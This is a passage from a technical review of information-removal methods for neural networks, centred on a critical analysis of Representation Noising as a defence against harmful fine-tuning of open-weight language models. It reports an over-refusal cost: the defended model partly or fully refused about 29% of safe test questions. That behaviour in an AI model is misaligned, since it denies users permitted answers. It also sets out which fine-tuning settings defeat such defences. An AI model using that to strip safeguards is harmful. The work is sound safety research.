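The loss on each row is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score if Y = 1 and minus the score if Y = 0. The two rows with Y = 1 have the same total score as the two with Y = 0, so the four values of m add up to zero. Because the loss is convex in m, its average is at least its value at m = 0, which is 1 bit. Predicting even odds without using Z also gives a loss of 1 bit, so Z contains no information about Y that linear predictors can use.

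A predictor that can multiply the two bits can extract all the information about Y, because Y = A + B − 2AB. With a score of 10(2Y − 1), its loss is below 0.0001 bits, and a larger multiplier brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. If a layer adds the product AB to Z, the mutual information with Y stays at 1 bit, but the linearly usable information rises from zero to 1 bit.

Training can also make information unusable to a linear predictor while leaving it recoverable. Suppose a layer stores the answer Y next to an unrelated fair bit A, and unlearning replaces Y with the exclusive-or of A and Y. By the same calculation, a linear predictor can no longer extract any information about Y, but one more nonlinear layer could recover it. A loss that removes usable information from one layer therefore does not guarantee that the information will be unusable in later layers.

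### Exact removal for linear predictors

Linear predictors fail on the exclusive-or because Z has the same average, (½, ½), for both values of Y. The argument is general: if every class has the same average representation, no linear predictor can beat the label-only baseline. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use this to remove a concept, such as gender, from a representation. Their method gives a formula for an edit that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept and changes the representation as little as possible:

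r(Z) = Z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (Z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of Z and Σ is its covariance matrix. Read from right to left, the formula centres Z and rescales it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then picks out the part that covaries with the label, which spans at most one direction when the label has two values. The formula undoes the rescaling and subtracts this part from Z. The result has zero covariance with the label, which *LEACE* shows is necessary and sufficient for every linear predictor to fail.

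In the exclusive-or example, the covariance is already zero, so P = 0 and LEACE changes nothing. Its guarantee holds even though Z still determines Y. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear predictors may also recover an erased concept from real data. The formula uses averages and covariances estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds on that sample but not necessarily on new data.

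Two further results show how narrow the guarantee is. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023) constructs a multiclass softmax classifier with linear scores that can indirectly recover an erased concept in some cases. *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the research group EleutherAI, describes a variant that uses each example's true label to make a smaller edit. The post warns that this can let nonlinear predictors extract more information, because the edit depends on the label.

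### The family a removal claim must name

Linear predictors are too small a family for a developer worried about misuse, because the layers after Z are nonlinear and anyone with the weights can retrain them. The family should contain at least those layers, with any weights an attacker could realistically find. It also needs a limit on the size of the weights or the precision of the activations. In the coin example, a linear predictor with unlimited weights can predict the coin as well from ±0.000027 as from ±1, whereas one whose weights cannot exceed 1 gains almost nothing from ±0.000027.

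The number of labelled examples also matters, because a large predictor trained on enough of them can learn the answers itself, whichever network produced Z. Fixing the family of predictors makes the claim testable, because Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating I_V from a sample. The bound grows with the complexity of the family and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. For example, a developer might claim that no network with the architecture of the last ten layers, trained on 10,000 labelled questions, can extract more than 0.01 bits about the answers to new questions from the activations at layer 20.

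## Representation Noising: the loss, the experiments and their limits

Rosati and colleagues introduced Representation Noising (RepNoise) in 2024 to remove information about harmful text from every layer of a language model before its release. They derived a training loss intended to lower mutual information, then tested the result by fine-tuning the defended model on harmful text. They did not specify a family of predictors that the removal should defeat.

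Representation Noising is a defence against an attacker who has the model's weights and a set of harmful prompts and responses, and who trains the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. The attack succeeds once the model's score on some measure of harm passes a threshold. The defender can act only before release, and tries to make the attack require more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. The defence should also preserve the model's other abilities, work against harmful examples the defender never saw, and let honest users train the model on harmless tasks.

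### The transition-probability argument

The theory behind RepNoise treats training as random motion. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018), by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, models the weights as a particle that drifts downhill on the loss surface while noise pushes it about. The probability of moving from starting weights w₀ to final weights w_f in a given time is

p(w_f | w₀) = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w₀)]/2D) × ∫ exp(−(1/2D) ∫ [½ẇ² + V(w)] dt) dw

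Here U is the loss on the new task, D is the strength of the noise, and ẇ is the velocity of the weights. V combines half the squared gradient of the loss with a divergence term that depends on curvature. The static factor, before the multiplication sign, depends only on the loss at the two ends of the transition. The other factor, called reachability, sums over all the paths between them. A transition with a large drop in loss is still unlikely if few probable paths connect its two ends.

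Rosati and colleagues simplify this formula by dropping the noise and setting the divergence term to zero. With θ₀ for the released weights and θ* for weights that minimise the loss L on harmful text, they write

p(θ* | θ₀) ≈ exp(−[L(θ*) − L(θ₀)]) × ∫ exp(−∫ ∇L(θ_t) dt) dθ

The gradient ∇L is a vector, so the formula makes sense only if ∇L stands for the gradient's size. The defender controls only θ₀. According to Theorem 1, the transition probability is lowest for the weights θ₀ that minimise I(X;Z), the information that the activations carry about the input. In their conference slides, Rosati and colleagues reduce the proof to two claims: lower I(X;Z) means a greater distance in loss between start and finish, and larger gradients during training. Both are supposed to make the transition less likely.

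The claim about distance has the wrong sign. If the final loss is 1 and the starting loss rises from 3 to 5, the static factor rises from e² ≈ 7.4 to e⁴ ≈ 54.6. The original formula behaves the same way, since a particle is more likely to end up at a point that lies further downhill. Gradient ascent on harmful text therefore increases the static factor, which the defender wants to decrease.

The proof bases its claim about gradients on the theorem of Wang and colleagues that a higher loss means less information. That theorem has the flaws already described, and it does not concern gradients. A higher loss also need not come with larger gradients. In a softmax head, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that token. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, but the size of the derivative only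 grows from 0.99 to 0.9999.

Larger gradients also do not make successful training unlikely. Along a path of plain gradient descent, ẇ = −∇U. Without the divergence term, the static factor's exponent along this path is (1/2D) ∫ ‖∇U‖² dt, and the other factor's exponent is the negative of this. The two cancel, so the path is no less probable on a steep slope than on a gentle one. The simplified formula does not show this cancellation because it drops the velocity term.

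The argument for RepNoise calls for steep slopes in the harmful loss, but in ordinary optimisation theory small gradients slow training. A small gradient step of size η lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖². In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) prove lower bounds on the loss that remains after a given number of steps. The bounds rise when the gradients along the way are smaller and when the curvature differs more between directions. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent on the full dataset, so it does not apply directly to a language model. Their defence, BECON, flattens the harmful loss around the released weights.

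The last step of the proof uses the data processing inequality to link the loss to I(X;Z). This bound limits information about the answer only when I(X;Z) is close to zero. In a language model, I(X;Z) equals H(X) at almost all weights, so the minimum in Theorem 1 lies at exceptional weights that training normally approaches but does not reach. The conclusion can fail even at those weights, as Rosati and colleagues (2026) show by constructing a network with zero mutual information that recovers in one gradient step.

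In the 2024 paper, Rosati and colleagues write that the divergence term omitted from the simplified formula might matter a great deal. Their slides list as limitations that RepNoise does not optimally minimise the transition probability and that it needs empirical validation. The theorem is best read as motivation for the loss, whose usefulness has to be judged from the experiments.

### The three-part loss

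The loss is

L_RepNoise = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the cross-entropy on harmless text, which keeps the model working. The ascent term is the cross-entropy on harmful text, and it has a minus sign in the loss, so training raises it. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. The weights α and β set the relative importance of the three terms.

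The method needs paired data. For the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. Each training step of Algorithm 1 then does the following:

1. It draws a batch of harmless texts and a batch of harmful ones.
2. It finds the tokens that the two texts in a pair share and masks them out of the harmful batch.
3. It computes the stability loss on the harmless batch.
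4. It runs the harmful batch through the model. At each layer, it applies the model's own head to the activations to get a cross-entropy for that layer, and it compares the activations with freshly drawn noise.
5. It averages the harmful losses and the noise losses over the layers, takes the logarithm of the average harmful loss, combines the three terms and updates the weights.

The mask is needed because both texts in a pair begin with the same question. Without it, the stability term would train the model to process the question normally while the other terms trained it to scramble the same tokens. Scrambling them could also prevent the model from refusing harmful questions properly, because it has to process a question correctly to do so.

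Applying the head at every layer is meant to stop training from making all its changes near the output. The logarithm limits the ascent term, because in practice the harmful loss grew large enough to dominate the other terms. The gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, so the same gradient of ℓ has a tenth of the effect at a loss of 10 that it has at a loss of 1.

Both the mask and the per-layer loss mattered. In the hardest of the main tests, the model's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 with the full method, 0.74 without the mask and 0.65 without the per-layer loss. An undefended model scored 0.73.

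The noise term uses each layer's activations from just before the skip connection adds them to the vector that bypasses the layer. Rosati and colleagues chose this point because the vectors after the addition resemble those of the previous layer, and it worked better than the other points they tried. But the bypassing vector still reaches the next layer, so turning one layer's contribution into noise does not remove the information that earlier parts of the network added to that vector.

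The paper also uses β inconsistently. In the formula above, β multiplies the ascent term, but in Algorithm 1 it multiplies the noise term. The paper's study of α and β describes β as the amount of noising, as in the algorithm, while its appendix on probes describes it as the weight on raising the harmful loss. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.001, so if the algorithm is right, the noise term had very little weight in training the main model.

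### What the noise term measures

The derivation and the implementation use different measures of distance from noise. The derivation uses the KL divergence between p(Z|X), the distribution of activations for a given input, and a standard Gaussian. Averaged over inputs, this divergence equals

I(X;Z) + KL(p(Z) ‖ N(0, I))

where p(Z) is the distribution of activations over all inputs together. The second part is never negative, so the average divergence is the kind of upper bound on I(X;Z) that removal requires. If it reached zero, every input would produce the same distribution of activations, and Z would reveal nothing about X.

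A deterministic network cannot use this loss directly. Each input gives a single vector, so p(Z|X) puts all its probability on one point, and its divergence from a Gaussian is infinite. Rosati and colleagues give other reasons for replacing it. They had only samples of the harmful activations, and KL divergence is not a true distance. Their substitute is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which estimates from two sets of samples whether they come from the same distribution:

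MMD² = E[k(Z, Z′)] + E[k(N, N′)] − 2 E[k(Z, N)]

Z and Z′ are activations for two independently drawn inputs, and N and N′ are two draws of noise. The kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2s²) measures similarity. It equals 1 when two vectors coincide and is close to 0 when they are far apart. MMD is large when activations resemble each other more than they resemble the noise, and is zero only if the activations and the noise have the same distribution. RepNoise uses a "multi-kernel" version that combines several values of the width s.

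MMD compares the whole batch of activations with the noise, regardless of which input produced which vector. It therefore corresponds to the second part of the sum above and leaves out I(X;Z), the part the method is supposed to reduce. Suppose X is a standard normal variable and the layer copies it, so Z = X. The activations then have the same distribution as the noise, so MMD is zero, but Z still determines X. If the answer Y is "yes" when X is positive and "no" otherwise, Z carries the full 1 bit about Y.

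Now suppose the layer outputs zero for every input. It carries no information at all, but its outputs do not look like Gaussian noise. With a kernel of width 1,

MMD² = 1 + 1/√3 − 2/√2 ≈ 0.163

The noise term thus gives a perfect score to the layer that has kept all the information about its input, while penalising the one that has lost it. A deterministic layer has no randomness of its own, so its activations can resemble noise only if they differ between inputs, and they then carry information about those inputs.

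The noise term might still reduce usable information. Later layers were trained on activations with a particular structure, and turning those activations into unstructured noise could make the answer harder to extract. This plausibly explains how RepNoise works, but it doesn't guarantee that mutual information falls.

Experiments that removed one term at a time also count against the theory, because the resistance came from combining the noise and ascent terms. If minimising I(X;Z) were enough, as Theorem 1 states, the noise term should provide protection without the ascent term. But in the mildest test, the model trained without the ascent term reached a harmfulness of 0.77, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may compress the representation in a way that makes it easier to learn from. The model trained without the noise term scored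 0.08 in the same test but 0.71 in the most demanding one.

### Results on Llama-2-7b-chat

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023 with safety training. The harmful questions and answers came from BeaverTails, a dataset of more than 330,000 question-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled as safe or unsafe, covering 14 kinds of harm. Rosati and colleagues varied the number of harmful training samples and the learning rate. After each round of fine-tuning, they asked the model unseen harmful questions. A classifier trained on BeaverTails rated each answer from 0 to 1, and the harmfulness score is the average of these ratings.

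| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 samples, lowest rate | 10,000 samples, lowest rate | 10,000 samples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Stability and ascent, no noise | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

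RepNoise was the only defence that worked in every condition of the main comparison. Gradient ascent slightly slowed the mildest fine-tuning but had no effect once fine-tuning used 10,000 samples. Extra training on refusals did not help. In these tests the defender trained on the same harmful samples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for the defence. RepNoise did about as well when it was trained on a random half of the samples and attacked with the other half, scoring 0.08 to 0.12.

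The defence also worked against kinds of harm it had not covered. Rosati and colleagues left one of five categories, such as violence or privacy, out of the defence and then fine-tuned on that category. The defended models scored at most 0.14, and the undefended ones up to 0.81. On a separate task, continuing toxic text, fine-tuning raised the undefended model's toxicity from 0.24 to as much as 0.74, while a model defended on that task stayed at or below 0.07.

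In the random-weights row, a network with the same architecture but no prior training scored higher than the undefended model after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples. Rosati and colleagues explain that it mimics the harmful text in the dataset. The classifier's scores in every row therefore measure whether an answer looks harmful, and are weak evidence of whether it would help anyone do harm. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, mostly agreed with the classifier (a rank correlation of 0.77), but it also rated whether answers broke a usage policy, not whether they would be of practical help.

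The random network also shows that a lack of information about harm cannot alone explain why RepNoise resists. That network started with no such information and reached 0.46 after 1,000 samples, when the RepNoise model was still at 0.08. The weights that RepNoise produces must therefore be harder to train on this kind of text than random weights.

In some cases, the defended model was "harder to train" because fine-tuning broke it. At certain learning rates outside the main comparison, RepNoise scored 0.00 because the model no longer produced fluent text. Rosati and colleagues also defended Llama-2-13b-chat and four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and none of the five scored above 0.12 after fine-tuning. They note that very low scores often came from models whose output had become nonsense. This hinders an attacker, but a collapse during fine-tuning does not show that the released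 model lacked the information.

RepNoise also depended on the model's existing safety training. When Rosati and colleagues applied it to plain Llama-2-7b, which has none, harmfulness fell from 0.58 to 0.08 but returned to 0.63 after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples at the lowest learning rate. A broader comparison of defences by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, likewise found that a defence's effectiveness depends jointly on the model's architecture and whether it has already had safety training.

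### Costs to other abilities

Representation Noising lowered scores on standard benchmarks only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and the largest drop was from 0.74 to 0.72 on a set of science questions. The defended model also remained trainable. After training on five tasks that require turning text into structured data, it scored within 0.01 of the undefended model on a measure of word overlap with the reference output.

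However, the model became noticeably more reluctant to answer harmless questions. Rosati and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which includes 250 questions that sound dangerous but are safe to answer, such as a request to define the word "bomb".

| Response to safe questions | Before RepNoise | After RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Partial refusal | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Refusal | 8.0% | 11.3% |

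The model fully or partly refused about 29% of safe questions, up from 12%, although the paper describes the increase in refusals as small. Full compliance with unsafe questions fell from 8.1% to 4.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Harmless training also weakened the defence somewhat. After training on one of the five text-to-data tasks, the defended model scored 0.27 for harmfulness on a test where it had otherwise scored 0.08. In another experiment, training on a large set of ordinary instructions raised harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.02 to 1.68 in the undefended model and from 1.16 to 2.13 in a RepNoise model. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence because both final scores are low, but the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one.

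### Evidence about depth

Rosati and colleagues attribute the method's success to its depth, meaning that it removes information from all layers, not only the last few. They compared the weights of the defended models with those of a harmfully fine-tuned model. The differences were concentrated in the last layers when the loss had only the stability and ascent terms, and were spread more evenly across the layers with the full RepNoise loss.

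To test whether this spread matters, they repeated the defence with parts of the 32-layer model frozen and then fine-tuned the resulting model on harmful text.

| Part frozen during the defence | 1,000 samples, lower rate | 10,000 samples, lower rate | 1,000 samples, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Nothing frozen | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
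| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defence failed completely when the early layers could not change, but it did not need changes to the head. This sets RepNoise apart from methods that suppress an output by editing the last layer. The result is good evidence about where the weights have to change, but weaker evidence about the information in the activations. Freezing a third of the layers alters the training problem, and Rosati and colleagues had tuned the settings for the full model. It also looks odd that freezing only the last layer led to a score of 0.67 in the middle column, while freezing layers 20–31, which appear to include the last layer, led to 0.13. Some of the differences in the table may be variation between training runs.

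Rosati and colleagues also applied the model's output head to each layer's activations and measured the log-probability of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Training with only the stability and ascent terms made harmful text less likely mainly near the last layer, while RepNoise did so at nearly every layer. They take this as a sign of "comprehensive and deep information removal".

But RepNoise trains on almost exactly this measurement. Its ascent term applies the same head to each layer and raises the loss there, so an even drop across the layers shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether H(Y|Z) rose or only the gap between H(Y|Z) and that head's loss. To tell which, one would have to train a new head for each layer on the frozen activations and check whether it could predict the harmful text.

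### The probe experiment

Rosati and colleagues did train probes, but to test whether a model's activations could be used to tell if a question-answer pair was harmful. They ran 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged the activations at each layer over the tokens. They then trained a linear classifier on 80% of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest, repeating this with ten random seeds.

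In the main text, the probe was significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the undefended one. A loss with only the stability and ascent terms did not significantly reduce the probe's accuracy. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise removes information about harmful representations and that the simpler loss does not.

The probe's result does not show how much I(Z;Y) fell, because the probe predicted only a label, harmful or harmless, while Y in the objective is the text of the harmful answer. A model can encode that a question is about making a weapon without encoding how to make one, and it has to detect harmful questions in order to refuse them. The ideal defence would therefore remove the content of the answers and leave this probe's accuracy high. Conversely, the probe's accuracy could fall because the activations for harmful and harmless text became harder to tell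 apart, even if the model kept all the content.

The experiment also used an earlier RepNoise model, trained with β = 4 instead of 0.001. When Rosati and colleagues repeated it on the model from the main results, probe accuracy averaged across layers was 0.003 lower than for the undefended model, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.065). The version with β = 4 lost more of the probed information but gave much less protection. In the study of settings, a model with β = 4 reached a harmfulness of 0.65 after demanding fine-tuning, compared with 0.12 for β = 0.001.

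Rosati and colleagues read β here as the weight on the ascent term, so they suggest that this term may explain the difference between the two models. If β is instead the weight on noise, as in Algorithm 1, a simpler explanation is that a weight 4,000 times larger disturbed the activations more.

Harmful fine-tuning did not raise the probe's accuracy on any model, and for the main RepNoise model accuracy fell by a further 0.006. Rosati and colleagues infer that this fine-tuning uses information already in the model and adds none. Their inference fits the undefended model, which can recognise harmful questions from the start. For the defended model, the result mainly confirms that recognising harm and producing harmful answers are separate abilities.

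A two-dimensional projection of the last layer's activations showed a similar result. RepNoise greatly reduced the spread of the harmful examples, but harmful and harmless examples remained separable along one of the two axes. Such a projection can miss structure in the thousands of dimensions it discards.

### Where the defence fails

Rosati and colleagues report several failures. Fine-tuning more aggressively than in the main comparison defeated the defence, bringing harmfulness back to 0.74 while the text stayed fluent.

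A modest change in the fine-tuning data also defeated the defence. A model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.06 after fine-tuning on a small sample from that dataset, but 0.74 after the same fine-tuning on harmful questions from another source. Extending the defence to examples from the new source lowered the score to 0.01. Protection against harmful questions did not carry over to toxic text either. In the mildest test on toxic text, a model defended on BeaverTails scored 0.63, worse than the 0.40 of an undefended model. RepNoise thus protects against training data that resembles the defender's own, but a defender seldom knows what data an attacker will use.

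The method also weakens easily when the defender's training settings change. Doubling the defence's learning rate raised the score after demanding fine-tuning from 0.12 to 0.74, and training for two passes over the data instead of one raised it to 0.78. Changing β by a factor of ten gave 0.38 in one direction and 0.75 in the other. Each new model needed its own hyperparameter search.

The random seed, which should not matter, had an equally large effect. In the most demanding main test, three seeds gave harmfulness scores of 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77. Their average, 0.54, is not far below the undefended model's 0.73. Rosati and colleagues used the seed that scored 0.11 for all the main results. They write that they did not select it for its performance, but they also used it when searching for good settings, so those settings may suit it in particular. In another appendix, they describe the seed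 that scored 0.77 as more robust than the one in the main results, which is inconsistent with these scores.

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B as a baseline for BECON. They built separate sets of BeaverTails examples for defence, fine-tuning and evaluation because they had found overlaps in the sets that earlier studies used. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to 699 malicious questions that a moderation model flags, so it is not directly comparable with the scores above.

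| Defence | Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Longer training | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | Longer training | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| RepNoise | Higher learning rate | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| BECON | Higher learning rate | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

On average, BECON did better than RepNoise in one test and about the same in the other. The methods differed more in consistency, with standard deviations of 14.8 and 20.1 points for RepNoise's scores and 1.7 and 0.8 for BECON's. Under the strongest fine-tuning that Nguyen and colleagues tried, both methods ended with harmful scores above 50.

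Nguyen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they kept the original α and β even though RepNoise is known to need tuning for each model. Careful tuning might have produced better averages, but the spread between seeds agrees with what Rosati and colleagues found in 2024. In both papers, the seed behind the main results was the one on which RepNoise did best in these tests.

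## Other ways to turn mutual information into a training loss

Representation Noising started from an upper bound on mutual information, but the loss Rosati and colleagues trained with left out the part they wanted to reduce. Other researchers have tried to keep the mutual information in the loss. Some estimate it from pairs of activations and answers, while others train a probe to extract the information and train the network to make the probe fail. Most of these methods need a second predictor alongside the network, and what they remove depends on how good that predictor is.

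### Why minimising needs an upper bound

Minimising a lower bound on I(Z;Y), such as Barber and Agakov's, may not remove any information. Most neural estimators are lower bounds because their designers wanted to maximise mutual information, usually to learn useful representations from unlabelled data.

InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced, is a popular example. It takes an activation vector z, its true answer y₁, and K − 1 other answers drawn at random. A network f, called a critic, gives each pairing a score, and the estimate is

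I_NCE = E[log(e^f(z,y₁) / ((1/K) Σ e^f(z,yₖ)))]

The estimate is high when the critic scores the true pairing well above the average. The true pairing is one of the K terms in that average, so its score can be at most K times the average, and the estimate cannot exceed log K. With 64 answers, the ceiling is 6 bits. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the bound is loose whenever the true mutual information is above log K. A representation with 20 bits of information about the answer could therefore lose half of it while the estimate stayed near 6 bits.

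A low InfoNCE estimate does not show that the mutual information is low, because a critic that gives every pairing the same score produces an estimate of zero for any representation. An encoder can therefore lower the estimate without removing the information, by moving its activations to where the critic fails to separate matched from mismatched pairs.

Better lower bounds would not solve this, and they also have limits. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proves that a high-confidence lower bound computed from N samples, without assumptions about the distribution, can grow no faster than ln N. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified version estimates it more accurately, but did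 not improve the representations that networks learned with it. InfoNCE can evidently help networks learn useful representations without measuring information well, but a removal method needs an accurate measurement because its aim is to reduce how much information remains.

The derivation of Representation Noising used one upper bound on mutual information, the average KL divergence between the distribution of activations for each input and a fixed Gaussian. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) point out in *CLUB* that this bound is loose unless the activations as a whole follow that Gaussian. In their simulations, its error was so large that they left it out of the main comparison.

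### The contrastive log-ratio upper bound

Cheng and colleagues propose a bound, CLUB, that needs no fixed Gaussian. For activations Z and answers Y it is

CLUB = E_matched[log p(Y|Z)] − E_shuffled[log p(Y|Z)]

The matched average is taken over activation vectors paired with their own answers, and the shuffled average is taken over vectors paired with independently drawn answers. If Z contains information about Y, an answer is more probable given its own activations than given another example's, so the difference is positive.

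The proof starts from the definition of mutual information, which has the same first term:

I(Z;Y) = E_matched[log p(Y|Z)] − E[log p(Y)]

The overall probability p(y) is the average of p(y|Z) over all activations. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log p(y|Z) is at most log p(y). CLUB therefore subtracts at most what the definition of I(Z;Y) subtracts, so it is never below I(Z;Y) and equals it only when Z and Y are independent.

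In the coin example, where Z agrees with Y 90% of the time, the matched average is −0.469 bits and the shuffled average is −1.737 bits. CLUB is the difference, 1.268 bits, which is more than twice the true mutual information of 0.531 bits and more than the 1 bit of uncertainty in the coin. At 70% agreement, CLUB is 0.244 bits and the true value is 0.119. At 50%, both are zero. The bound is loose, but pushing it to zero forces Z and Y to be independent.

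The difficulty is that nobody knows p(Y|Z) for a real network. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a trained predictor q, which gives the variational version, vCLUB. Expanding the averages shows what the replacement does:

vCLUB = I(Z;Y) + D(q) − gap(q)

Here, as before, gap(q) is the excess of q's loss over H(Y|Z), and D(q) is the average KL divergence between the overall answer frequencies and q's predictions. vCLUB is not an upper bound when gap(q) exceeds D(q), meaning q fits shuffled pairs better than real ones.

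If the predictor q ignores Z, vCLUB is zero, however much information Z carries about Y. The reliably wrong head from the earlier example assigns 1% probability to the true value when Z = Y, which makes vCLUB −3.31 bits even though Z carries 1 bit. An encoder can therefore lower vCLUB by making q wrong, just as gradient ascent can raise the task loss without removing any information.

To prevent this, training alternates between the two networks. Each step draws a batch, refits q to predict the true answers, computes vCLUB with the new q, and then updates the encoder. Comparing every activation vector with every answer in the batch is slow, so a faster version picks one random wrong answer per example. This doesn't change the expected value, because vCLUB is an average of logarithms.

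If gap(q) is at most ε, the true mutual information exceeds vCLUB by at most ε. This guarantee has little practical use, because computing gap(q) requires H(Y|Z), and with H(Y|Z) we could compute the mutual information directly. In a transformer, the gap is also likely to be large, since H(Y|Z) reflects what the best possible predictor could extract, so vCLUB is better treated there as a rough guide to usable information.

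The experiments support CLUB as a practical training loss. On simulated data with known mutual information, it had the smallest bias of the estimators tested, while the lower bounds were mostly too low. Cheng and colleagues then trained image classifiers to separate what an image shows from its visual style by minimising the mutual information between two sets of features. In one test, a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits had to recognise digits on coloured backgrounds. Accuracy was 94.6% with the sampled version of CLUB, 88.4% with the best lower bound, and 76.4% with the fixed-Gaussian upper bound. A very loose upper bound is evidently not enough. These scores measure classification performance, not how much information remained.

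### Correcting for the predictor's error

Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, add the missing gap back. Their bound is

I(Z;Y) ≤ −E[log q̄(Y)] + E_matched[log q(Y|Z)] + gap(q)

where q̄(y) is the average probability that q gives to y across all activations. The last two terms always add up to −H(Y|Z), however bad q is. The first is a cross-entropy, so it is at least H(Y). The bound therefore holds for every q, and it is exact when the average predictions match the answer frequencies. For the reliably wrong head it gives 1 − 6.64 + 6.64 = 1 bit, the correct value.

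A second version replaces gap(q) with a Rényi divergence:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) log E[R^(α−1)], with R = p(Y|Z)/q(Y|Z)

For α above 1, this divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, and it approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1. Raising α puts more weight on answers to which q assigns far too little probability. It also makes the bound looser, though still valid. Developers can also use α to adjust how strongly training removes the information.

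Both versions depend on R, which contains the unknown p(Y|Z). Colombo and colleagues estimate R with another network, which learns to tell real pairs from pairs whose answer came from q. If this critic gives a pair probability s of being real, R is roughly s/(1 − s). An error in this estimate can undo the correction. For the reliably wrong head, the true ratio is 100, and a critic that estimated it as 10 would lower the bound to −2.32 bits. Colombo and colleagues therefore call the trained versions "surrogates".

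They tested the surrogates on tweets, training a classifier to detect sentiment, or whether a tweet was part of a conversation, while hiding the author's race. After training, they fitted a new classifier to predict race from the representations, for which chance accuracy was 50%. Both surrogates reduced the new classifier's accuracy to chance, but accuracy on the main task dropped by 5%. With vCLUB, increasing the weight led to only two outcomes. Either the new classifier still reached about 60%, or its accuracy fell to about 50% and the representations kept few features useful for the main task.

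### Training a network against a probe

The adversarial approach needs no explicit bound. A probe with weights φ learns to predict Y from Z, while the network with weights θ learns to do its main task and defeat the probe:

min over θ of [task loss(θ) − λ min over φ of probe loss(θ, φ)]

If the inner minimum is taken over every possible predictor, it equals H(Y) − I(Z;Y) by the best-predictor identity. Since H(Y) is constant, the outer minimisation then reduces I(Z;Y). With a limited family of probes, the outer minimisation reduces the information usable by that family.

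All of this assumes that the probe is optimal for the current network. When it is not, its loss overstates H(Y|Z), and the network can improve its score without limit by making the probe confidently wrong. Colombo and colleagues saw adversarial training break down as a result, once λ exceeded 5 on the tweets and at a λ of 0.01 on restaurant reviews with five categories to hide. An optimal probe never has a higher loss than the best probe that ignores Z, so a loss above that level is a sign that the probe needs refitting.

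Many implementations update the encoder and the probe in one pass using gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the probe's gradient before it reaches the encoder. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an unlearning method by Sepahvand and colleagues that treats the forget set and a held-out validation set as two domains and uses gradient reversal to erase the representations of the forget set. The method is meant to hide whether an example belongs to the forget set, which suits a claim about privacy better than a claim that the model has lost a dangerous ability.

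Two papers from 2018 warned that a probe's failure to recover information is weak evidence that the information has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers to hide facts about the writer of each text. Across several tasks and datasets, the adversary performed at chance during training, but a classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better. They advised against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive features.

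In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) measured the difference as they increased the weight on the adversarial loss. Their encoder turned reviews into vectors that were supposed to hide whether each review was positive or negative.

| Weight on the adversarial loss | Accuracy of the training adversary | Accuracy of a fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|
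| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% |
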